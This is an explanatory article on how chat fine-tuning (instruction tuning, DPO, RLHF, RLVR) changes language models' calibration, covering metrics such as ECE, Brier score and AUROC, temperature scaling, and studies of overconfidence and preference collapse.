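# How fine-tuning chat models for tone, persona or refusals affects their calibration

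## What calibration means and how it is measured in chat models

A chat model is a language model that a developer has trained further, after its initial training on large amounts of text, to answer questions and follow instructions in conversation. This further training, called fine-tuning, changes the model's tone, habits and skill, and can also change how sure it appears to be. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) tested Mistral-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, before and after instruction tuning on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects. Accuracy was almost the same, at 59.6% for the base model and 59.7% for the tuned model, but the tuned model expressed more confidence. When asked for the probability that its chosen answer was right, it gave 91.5% on average, compared with 84.9% for the base model. The gap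 was larger for the models' internal probabilities, whose average distance from actual accuracy rose from 1.2 percentage points in the base model to 22.3 in the tuned model. Mistral's fine-tuning was broad and did not target one behaviour such as warmth or refusal, so this example illustrates the problem but does not show how narrow fine-tuning causes it.

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right at that confidence. The standard illustration comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*: out of 100 answers that each carry a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. Perfect calibration means that this holds at every level of confidence:

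P(answer is right, given confidence p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

Calibration is a property of a set of answers. A single wrong answer given with 0.8 confidence is no evidence of bad calibration, since a fifth of such answers should be wrong. Calibration also differs from accuracy. A model that is right 40% of the time and gives each answer a confidence of 0.40 is perfectly calibrated, even though most of its answers are wrong.

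### Where the confidence comes from

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j)),

where z(k) is the logit of option k and the sum runs over all options. Suppose a question has four options with logits 3, 1, 0 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04.

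The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the answer token. For a multiple-choice question, the researcher ends the prompt with something like "Answer:" and reads off the probabilities of the letters A to D. This works because each answer is a single token and the prompt lists the options. In free text, the probabilities are harder to interpret. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) point out in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that "Washington" and a longer phrase naming George Washington as the first US president are both correct, and the probability splits between them. A low probability for one wording may only mean that there were many good wordings.

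Kadavath and colleagues therefore studied another reading, called P(True). The model first proposes an answer. The researcher then puts the question and the proposed answer into a new prompt, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability of "True", which is a single token however long the answer was. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compute P(True) from two logits. They subtract the logit of "False" from the logit of "True" and pass the difference z through 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

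Both of these readings are token-probability confidence and need access to the model's internals, or at least to its output probabilities. To get stated confidence, the researcher only has to ask the model how sure it is, and the model writes "90%" or "fairly sure". Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, used both forms, and for the verbal form they mapped seven phrases from "very low" to "very high" onto evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. Stated confidence is what an ordinary user sees, but it is rather coarse. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a whole number from 0 to 100 and found that each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote "100" for 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. Such habitual answers may reflect which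 numbers are common in text as much as anything about the question.

Different readings of a model's confidence often give different calibration results, even for one model on one exam. For the base version of Gemma 3 (4B), Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured a calibration error on MMLU of 0.06 from the answer letters, 0.02 from P(True) and 0.46 from stated percentages. So the claim that a model "is well calibrated" is incomplete unless it specifies the reading, and fine-tuning that worsens calibration on one reading may not affect it on another.

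Those figures also depend on which answers are scored. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues scored the confidence in all four options of each question, while most work scores only the option the model picked. For example, if a model gives 0.90 confidence to any answer a researcher shows it, and 80% of its own picks are right, its calibration error is 0.10 when only those picks are scored. When all four options are scored, the error is 0.65, because only a quarter of them are right. Both methods are legitimate, and scoring every option also tests whether confidence drops for wrong answers, but their results should not be compared with each other.

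### Expected calibration error

Since confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, few answers share exactly the same one, and the definition of calibration can't be checked value by value. The usual way round this is to sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of those gaps, with each bin counting in proportion to its size:

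ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|,

where n(b) is the number of answers in bin b, N is the number of all answers, acc(b) is the share of right answers in the bin and conf(b) is its average confidence. Zero is perfect. Here is the calculation for 1,000 invented answers that fall into three bins:

| Answers in bin | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Gap × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
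| 600 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.090 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 1,000 | | | | ECE = 0.105 |

Most of the error comes from the top bin because it holds the most predictions and has the largest gap between confidence and accuracy. Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.15. Guo and colleagues recommend it for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters more than the average.

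The ECE formula uses absolute values, so it doesn't show the direction of the error. A model with an ECE of 0.10 may be overconfident, underconfident, or overconfident on some answers and underconfident on others. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports overconfidence separately, as average confidence minus accuracy. Its eleven models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, but almost all of them were underconfident on the easier question sets. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) includes the same signed gap for the same reason.

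In the Mistral example, ECE misses a rise in overconfidence because it ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy. The base model's average stated confidence was 25.3 points above its accuracy and the tuned model's was 31.8 points above, but the ECE of stated confidence fell slightly, from 36.6 to 35.4 points. If every bin had been overconfident, the base model's ECE would have equalled its average gap of 25.3 points, so the excess must come from bins where confidence was below accuracy. Tuning raised confidence throughout, which made overconfident bins worse and underconfident bins better, so the ECE barely changed.

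ECE also depends on how the researcher draws the bins. For example, a model might give 100 answers at 0.92 confidence, all of them right, and 100 at 0.98, of which 90 are right. In one bin, they have an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.95, so the ECE is zero. In separate bins, each group is off by 0.08, so the ECE is 0.08. Splitting a bin can raise the ECE but never lower it, because errors that cancelled out within the bin may now be counted. The effect is strong for stated confidence because so many answers sit on a few round numbers near the top of the scale. Using the same GPT-5.2 answers and confidence on MMLU each time, Dai and Wang got an ECE of 0.082 with 10 bins of equal width, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20. With 10 bins holding equal numbers of answers, it was 0.051.

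Adding bins also adds noise, because each bin then holds fewer answers. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 20 answers at 0.80 confidence, the share that are correct will still differ from 80% by about 7 percentage points on average, by chance. ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's gap, so these deviations add up instead of cancelling out. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) showed this by simulating a perfectly calibrated classifier a million times and finding that the measured ECE was systematically above zero. The bias was worst for well-calibrated models. Bins with equal numbers of answers reduced it, and the best number of bins grew with the sample size.

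*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows theoretically that, for a squared version of ECE, the bias becomes negligible only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of answers, for instance with its cube root. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) found a similar pattern in real data when it computed one model's ECE on random subsets of a pronoun-choice test. Subsets of 50 sentences gave an average ECE of 0.263 with a standard deviation of 0.038, and subsets of 500 gave 0.240 with a standard deviation of 0.008. An ECE change of 0.03 in a fine-tuning experiment with 50 test questions is therefore very weak evidence that calibration changed. Smoothing can reduce the effect of bin edges, and *ConfidenceBench* reports a smoothed ECE alongside the binned one, but most of the literature still uses 10 or 15 bins of equal width.

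### Telling right answers from wrong ones

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence p in an answer and the outcome y, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)².

A lower Brier score is better. On a true-or-false question, a model that always gives 0.5 scores 0.25. The 1,000 answers in the table score 0.198, of which only about 0.014 comes from miscalibration (the squared gaps, weighted by bin size). The remaining 0.184 reflects the mixture of right and wrong answers at each level of confidence, which would remain even if every gap were zero. This is why Terven and colleagues warn that a better Brier score doesn't by itself show better calibration. The score can also improve because the model has become more accurate or better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

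That last ability is called discrimination, and it is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The answers in the table have an AUROC of 0.62, which is poor, because 120 of the 265 wrong answers are in the top bin. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them would make the ECE much worse but leave AUROC unchanged.

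Discrimination matters most for selective answering, where a system answers only if its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise declines or hands the question to a person. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. With a threshold of 0.9, the model in the table answers 60% of questions, and 20% of its answers are wrong. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 raises coverage to 90% and selective risk to 23%. With no threshold, the model answers every question, and 26.5% of its answers are wrong. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold.

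The area under that curve (AURC) summarizes it in one number, and lower is better. It is the average of the error rates for the most confident answer, the two most confident, the three most confident, and so on through all the answers. Mistakes at high confidence weigh heavily because they count in every later error rate. With four answers and one mistake, the area is 0.06 if the mistake is the least confident answer and 0.52 if it is the most confident.

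A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.80 and is right 80% of the time has an ECE and a maximum calibration error of zero. Its Brier score is 0.16, which is better than the 0.198 of the model in the table. But its confidence is useless for selective answering, because any threshold below 0.80 lets every answer through, including the 20% that are wrong, and any threshold above 0.80 lets none through. Its AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers get the same confidence.

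A poorly calibrated model can also separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Suppose a model gives 0.30 to each of 800 right answers and 0.20 to each of 200 wrong ones. Its ECE is a very poor 0.60, but a threshold of 0.25 keeps every right answer and removes every wrong one. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) concludes from cases like these that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for selective answering. That seems logically right, but it slightly understates the value of calibration when someone has to choose the threshold in advance. If a right answer scores 1 − t points, a wrong one loses t points and declining scores zero, then answering raises the expected score exactly when the chance of being right exceeds t. A calibrated model can apply that rule directly, whereas finding the 0.25 threshold for the model above would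 require labelled examples.

An experiment by Terven and colleagues with Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, shows how much a filter can gain from better discrimination. They kept the model's answers fixed and changed only the score that decided which ones to release. A filter on calibrated P(True) released 20.2% of answers on average, and 23.0% of those were wrong. A separately trained selector, calibrated on the same 500 questions, released 30.9%, of which 14.5% were wrong. Because both chose from the same answers, the selector could release more with a lower error rate only by ranking them better. The gain didn't carry over well to a second dataset, NQ-Open, where the selector still scored worse than a system that never answers.

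*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that a predictor with uniformly high confidence can have a deceptively low ECE when most of its answers are right. For example, a model that is right 97% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.99 has an ECE of 0.02, but its confidence scores don't help users identify the 3% of answers that are wrong.

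### Three kinds of damage

Fine-tuning can worsen a model's ECE through different kinds of changes, and some damage doesn't show up in ECE at all. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, half with a confidence of 0.9 and half with 0.6. If 90% of the first half and 60% of the second half are right, the model is perfectly calibrated. The table shows this hypothetical model and three versions of it that fine-tuning has damaged.

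| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 75% | 75% | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Confidence rises, accuracy stays | 75% | 92% | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy falls, confidence stays | 58% | 75% | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| Confidence stops separating right from wrong | 75% | 75% | 0.15 | 0.50 |

When a model's confidence rises but its accuracy doesn't change, its confidence scores are too high (in this example, they rise from 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.98 and 0.86). Mistral's answer probabilities on MMLU changed in this way. The ranking of answers by confidence can stay the same, and if it does, someone with labelled examples can work out how much to lower the scores.

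When accuracy falls and confidence stays the same, the ECE can be identical, at 0.17 in both rows. But in this case, adjusting the model's confidence won't restore the lost accuracy. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before attempting a question, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. The training labels recorded which questions the model could solve at the outset. When they trained Qwen3-4B to output only that decision, its performance on science questions fell to about a fifth of what it had been. Its decisions kept moving closer to the original labels, even though those labels no longer matched what it could solve.

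The loss of separation is the easiest to miss. In the table's last row, the model still gives 0.9 to half of its answers and 0.6 to the rest, but both halves are now 75% right, so average confidence still equals accuracy. ECE detects the change here, but if the confidences had all been 0.75, ECE would have been zero and only AUROC or the risk-coverage curve would have shown the loss.

The study by Yang and colleagues gives another example. After training on explanations from a stronger model, Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of maths questions itself and could solve 81.8%. Only 79.0% of its individual decisions were correct, however, so the close match between those two rates is not evidence of excellent self-knowledge. Always choosing "solve" would have been correct for 81.8% of the questions.

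*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tracked models as they trained on example answers and found one way that training can scramble the ranking of answers by confidence. Many outputs gained probability from one pass over the data to the next, and the quality of those outputs often fell. Rising confidence in worsening answers does more harm than a uniform rise, because a single downward correction can't undo it.

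### Temperature scaling and matrix scaling

Both of these methods adjust a model's probabilities after training and leave the model itself alone. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax:

q = softmax(z / T).

With T above 1 the probabilities become more even, and with T below 1 they become more extreme. For the earlier logits of 3, 1, 0 and 0, the top option has a probability of 0.81 at T = 1, 0.55 at T = 2 and 0.98 at T = 0.5. As T grows without limit, all options approach the same probability, and as T approaches zero, the top option's probability approaches 1. Dividing by a positive number never changes which logit is largest, so the model picks the same answers and its accuracy does not change. With two options, as in P(True), the ranking of answers across different questions and the AUROC also stay the same. With more options, some answers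 can change rank across questions.

To find T, a researcher takes a fresh set of questions with known answers and chooses the value that makes those answers most probable, which means minimising the average of −log q(correct option). Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that this problem is convex in the inverse temperature, 1/T. There is a single best value as long as the model gets at least one question wrong. If it gets them all right, the best temperature goes to zero and the adjusted model becomes certain of everything, which is a risk with a small set of easy questions. The researcher doesn't need the logits, because the logarithms of the probabilities give the same result. The arithmetic is the same as for the temperature setting that makes a chatbot's text more or less random, but here T is fitted to labelled data instead of chosen by taste.

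Matrix scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced in the same paper, allows a more flexible adjustment:

q = softmax(Wz + b),

where W is a square matrix with a row and a column for each option and b is a list of offsets. Each new logit is a weighted mix of all the old ones, plus a constant. With four options there are 20 numbers to fit where temperature scaling has one, and with 100 options there are 10,100. Vector scaling sits in between and restricts W to its diagonal, so that each option has its own multiplier and offset. Unlike temperature scaling, these methods can change which option comes out on top, and accuracy can then move in either direction.

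### How developers fine-tune a model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example responses. Each example pairs a prompt x with a response o, and training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss

L = −Σ log p(o | x),

which is small when the model gives the example responses a high probability. A set of cheerful replies produces a cheerful model and a set of refusals produces one that refuses. Nothing in this loss distinguishes the words that carry the facts from the words that carry the tone.

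Over unlimited data, the average loss is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. Real training sets are finite, however, and Guo and colleagues describe how this can make image classifiers overconfident on new examples. Once a classifier labels nearly every training example correctly, it can reduce the loss further by raising its confidence.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a fine-tuning method that uses fewer computing resources and works with any training objective. It freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of the model's weight matrices, expressed as the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, about 16.8 million numbers, a correction of rank 16 has about 131,000, or less than 1%. The small size of the correction tends to limit how much fine-tuning overwrites the model's existing behaviour, but doesn't guarantee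 it. In one comparison by Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B kept 99% of its original maths performance after SFT with LoRA, against 72% after SFT of all the weights at a reduced learning rate.

Preference training uses judgements about which responses are better. With reinforcement learning, developers typically collect comparisons between responses, train a reward model to predict which response people would prefer, and then train the chat model to produce responses that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference. Neither method pushes the model towards true probabilities as the SFT loss does. If people prefer answers that sound certain, or the reward model scores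 them higher, training makes the model sound more certain, whether or not it is right. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that, with the same data and the same Qwen3-4B model, SFT produced well-calibrated confidence while reinforcement learning and DPO degraded it.

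## How ordinary chat training changes calibration

Experiments on tone, warmth or refusal usually start from a model already trained for chat, which has usually lost some calibration in that training. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, trace this observation to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but poorly calibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Later work on open models mostly agrees, but researchers disagree about which stage of training causes the loss. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the loss to the habit of optimizing for accuracy without measuring calibration. That may explain why developers let the problem persist, but it doesn't explain how the problem arises.

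### Why pretraining tends to give calibrated probabilities

Pretraining penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means, as the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) explains, that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by predicting the true probabilities. Suppose a certain kind of sentence continues with "Paris" 60% of the time and with "Lyon" the other 40%. A model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 has an average loss of 0.673. At 0.7 the average loss is 0.696, and at 0.9 it is 0.984, because the added loss in the "Lyon" cases outweighs the reduction in the "Paris" cases. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) sets out that the loss on a whole text is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so predicting the true probabilities is best at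 every step.

No real model reaches the minimum of this loss, so the argument needs a weaker condition, which *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) supplies. If a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 0.7, shifting some probability away from the favoured answer on those questions would reduce its loss. The paper proves that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of this type would help. It then assumes, with only partial proof, that pretraining finds any correction that is easy for the model to learn. For free-text answers, learning the correction requires the model to predict how its own answers will be distributed before it writes the first word.

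They tested the idea in more than 650 evaluations. For each question they sampled 50 answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, and small ones did about as well as large ones. Instruction-tuned models were often overconfident. Base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on maths. On school maths problems, their most common answer was almost always right but made up well under 100% of the 50 samples. This poor calibration fits the theory, since a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it.

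SFT uses the same log loss as pretraining, but that loss guarantees calibration only on text like the training text, and exam questions are rather unlike friendly chat replies. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) makes this argument and suggests that SFT also makes a model's internal features less diverse, which would worsen calibration on unfamiliar questions. Label smoothing, which trains the model to give each example token a probability slightly below 100%, reduced calibration error for every model and dataset tested, with little loss of accuracy. This supports the idea that SFT pushes probabilities too close to certainty, but it doesn't test the explanation about features.

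### Instruction tuning and the chat format

Developers turn a base model into a chat model by training it further and wrapping every message in a chat template, a fixed layout that marks the user's and the assistant's turns. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the effects of the two by testing six pairs of open models on MMLU. They gave the base model and the tuned model in each pair the same plain prompt, then gave the tuned model the question again in its chat template. They measured confidence as the probability of the answer letter.

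| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned with template | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% → 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% → 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% → 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% → 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% → 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
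| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% → 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, tuning raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points, and the template added another 2.7. Accuracy rose in every pair, so the extra error can't come from lost accuracy. The effect varied a lot between models, with ECE rising by 36 points for Gemma 3 (4B) but only 5 for Llama 3.1 (70B).

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they scored the confidence in all four options, but the tuned Gemma 3 (4B) has a Brier score of 0.416 in its chat template, which is too high for an average over all four. The four probabilities add up to at most 1, so at 58% accuracy that average could not exceed about 0.36. The reported figures fit a calculation that scores only the letter the model picked. If the paper did this, its figures are easier to compare with other work, and its conclusion about tuning still holds.

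Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models for their confidence in each option, using P(True), stated percentages and verbal phrases. The tuned models had a higher ECE than their base versions in all 18 combinations of model and method. Proskurina and colleagues found more mixed results across nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. After tuning, the ECE of the answer probabilities rose in all nine, but the ECE of stated confidence fell in six.

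Llama-3.1-8B's results on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, show how that can happen. Its accuracy was 82.2% both before and after tuning, but its average stated confidence rose from 49.2%, which was much too low, to 90.4%, which was somewhat too high. The ECE of stated confidence therefore fell from 33.0 to 8.5 points. Proskurina and colleagues scored only the answer each model picked, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues scored every option, which penalizes uniformly high confidence much more. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement.

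Proskurina and colleagues also sampled five explanations for each answer and measured how much they overlapped. After tuning, the explanations became more alike in all nine combinations. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, this remained true when they kept only questions where the model picked the same answer before and after tuning, and cut the explanations to equal length. The variety of word pairs within the explanations rose in some cases and fell in others. Neither overlap nor variety moved consistently with calibration. The growing overlap still matters to anyone who treats agreement among repeated samples as evidence, because similar explanations provide less independent evidence.

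### Higher confidence in the assistant's turn

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the chat format also makes tuned models more confident in answers presented as their own, an effect they call ownership bias. They showed a tuned model a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn. Confidence was higher when it was in the assistant's turn, by an average of 15.8 points with P(True), 18.1 with stated percentages and 26.8 with verbal phrases. For GPT-5.2, the gaps were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. The effect also appeared on school maths, questions about common misconceptions and MMLU questions without listed options.

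Only one of a question's four options is correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the total was between 198% and 315% when the answers were in the assistant's turn, and between 135% and 243% when they were in the user's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting the answer as the user's when asking for confidence, which reduced calibration error without retraining.

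The model's "own answer" was sometimes one it would never have chosen, because the researchers inserted each of the four options. The experiment therefore measures the effect of where an answer appears in the conversation. For stated percentages, the wording also differed slightly, with "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. Even so, two studies that place the answer in different turns can get quite different confidence from the same model.

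### Confident errors on factual questions

An average such as ECE can hide the errors that matter most for selective answering, which are wrong answers with confidence above a high threshold. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted these errors for five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on 22,267 factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities and set the threshold at 0.95. The middle column below is calculated from their counts of right and wrong answers above that threshold.

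| Model | Wrong answers at 0.95 or above, base → tuned | Share of answers at 0.95 or above that are wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 3.9% → 24.8% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 2.6% → 25.6% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 2.6% → 10.7% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 3.2% → 10.5% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 3.7% → 23.5% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

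The tuned models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the base models, partly because they gave many more answers with high confidence, including right ones. But the share of high-confidence answers that were wrong also rose. If a model is well calibrated, no more than 5% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.95 or above should be wrong. All five base models met that standard, and none of the tuned models did.

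Sampling the models again didn't expose these errors. When Huang and colleagues drew ten new answers to each question that a tuned model had got confidently wrong, 68.4% of the errors came back as the same wrong name. This repetition defeats semantic entropy, which samples several answers, groups them by meaning and treats a wide spread as a sign of doubt. Its AUROC was 0.78 on base models but 0.51 on tuned ones, barely better than guessing, so tuning had damaged discrimination as well as calibration.

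The exact numbers are uncertain. In the table above, the tuned models were also 8 to 11 points less accurate than the base models. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 55.3% to 45.6%, so if the tuned model was overconfident throughout, roughly 10 of the 24 points of added ECE came from lost accuracy. However, a breakdown by dataset in the same paper shows accuracy rising, from about 39% to 51% for this model when the two datasets are combined. The counts of confident errors also differ between tables. For Qwen3-8B, they rise from 50 to 1,768 in one table (a factor of 35) and from 92 to 924 in another (a factor of 10). Every version shows a large increase, but the multiplier for any single model is unreliable.

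Huang and colleagues also used different prompts for the two groups, giving the base models an instruction and two solved examples but putting the question in a chat template for the tuned models. To check whether the template was responsible for the tuned models' extra confident errors, they gave three of these models only the question. Without the template, tuned Mistral-7B made 864 confident errors, compared with 1,630 with the template and 63 for the base model. The corresponding counts were 378, 924 and 92 for Qwen3-8B, and 108, 637 and 18 for LLaMA-3-8B.

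They conclude that changes to the models' weights cause most of the problem, but their counts don't support this very well. Removing the template eliminated about half of the added errors in Mistral-7B, two thirds in Qwen3-8B and 85% in LLaMA-3-8B. The bare prompt also lacked the instruction and examples given to the base models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used matching prompts, so their finding that tuning matters much more than the template is better evidence, at least for multiple-choice questions.

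### The stages of chat training compared

Huang and colleagues also followed Tülu 3, a chat version of Llama 3.1 (8B) whose training data and intermediate models are public. After SFT and DPO, its developers used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether an answer is right. Answers were about three tokens long at every stage, so the confidence scores are comparable. The entropy in the last column measures how widely the model spreads its probability across possible first tokens of the answer.

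| Stage | Wrong answers at 0.95 or above | Right answers at 0.95 or above, share of all questions | Share of answers at 0.95 or above that are wrong | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 6.5% | 4.1% | 3.63 |
| After SFT | 258 | 13.3% | 8.0% | 2.82 |
| After DPO | 621 | 21.3% | 11.6% | 2.15 |
| After RLVR | 852 | 24.6% | 13.5% | 1.94 |

Each stage increased the number of confident errors, with SFT producing the largest relative increase and DPO the largest absolute one. In a second sequence, based on Mistral-7B, the count of confident errors went from 186 to 13 after SFT and then to 655 after DPO, but the answers also grew from about 3 tokens to about 10 and then to 30 or more. A long sentence contains many words that could have been different, which lowers its average probability whether or not the model is sure of the fact. Nakkiran and colleagues avoided this problem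 by comparing the meanings of answers. They tested a closely related Mistral sequence and found that the DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated.

RLVR can harm calibration because it rewards correct answers rather than honest probabilities. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has 40%. A model that gives them in those proportions is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while a model that always gives the first is right 60% of the time. Training that maximizes the reward therefore favours certainty, even when the model has no grounds for it.

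Huang and colleagues looked for the origin of this certainty in Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to intermediate layers, and measured the gap between the two highest logits. The gap stayed below about 0.3 through layer 26, then grew to more than 4 within three layers. They present this jump as the point where overconfidence emerges, but it also appeared in confident answers that were right and in the base model's rare confident errors. Because they selected all of these cases for high final confidence, the measurement shows how a confident answer forms in this model. Tuning changed how often this happened with wrong answers.

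### Preference collapse

The usual explanation for lost calibration in DPO and RLHF is preference collapse. In Xiao and colleagues' account, people often disagree about which of two responses is better. Perhaps only 60% would choose the winner, but the trained model comes to favour it by much more than 60 to 40. The model then does the same with pairs that weren't in the training data. On a multiple-choice question, it puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not that letter is correct. Its accuracy hardly changes, so its confidence is too high.

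The first step follows from the mathematics of the training objective. RLHF maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and DPO has the same optimum:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β),

where π₀ is the starting model, r(y) is the reward for response y and β sets the strength of the penalty. If 60% of people prefer A to B, the standard reward model gives A a reward that is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405, higher. Suppose the starting model gave A and B equal probability. With β = 1, the trained model would choose A over B 60% of the time, which matches people's preferences. With β = 0.1, the ratio becomes exp(4.05), or about 58 to 1, and the model would choose A 98% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) accordingly treats preference collapse as the extreme case of a bias that the penalty term introduces.

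Real preference data makes this worse, because each pair typically appears once, with a single winner and no record of how many people would have disagreed. The DPO loss for such a pair is

−ln σ(βΔ),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) and Δ measures how far training has raised the log probability of the winner relative to the loser. This loss keeps falling as Δ grows, however large Δ already is. The log loss in SFT also falls until the example has a probability of 1, but there the varied continuations of similar prompts pull against each other and keep the probabilities moderate.

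The later steps in the chain have less support. Xiao and colleagues measured ECEs between 0.14 and 0.20 on exam questions for four models that had gone through DPO or RLHF, but they chose these models partly because their calibration was poor. In their tests the official chat version of Llama-3.1-8B was decently calibrated, which fits its fairly small increase in the studies by Proskurina and colleagues and by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. Preference collapse would produce high confidence in one letter, but so would other causes, such as reward models that favour confident wording, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues mention.

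*Know When You're Wrong* compared SFT and DPO on classification tasks, where human preference for confident language could not affect the result. Each DPO pair consisted of the correct label and a randomly chosen wrong one, with the correct label always preferred. DPO still made calibration worse, while SFT on the same labels did not. The DPO objective therefore seems able to cause overconfidence even without biased preferences, though this evidence comes from a single small model, Qwen3-4B, and a low β of 0.05.

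### A limit on the preference margin

If unlimited growth of Δ is the problem, a limit should help. Huang and colleagues changed the DPO loss to

−ln σ(min(βΔ, M)), with M = 3.8 × exp(−H / ln|V|),

where H is the entropy of the starting model's prediction and |V| is the size of its vocabulary. Once βΔ reaches M, raising it further no longer reduces the loss, so that pair stops pushing the model. In the DPO model of preferences, σ(βΔ) is the probability that people prefer the winner. A cap of 3.8 corresponds to 98%. If the starting model was maximally uncertain, M falls to 1.4, which corresponds to 80%.

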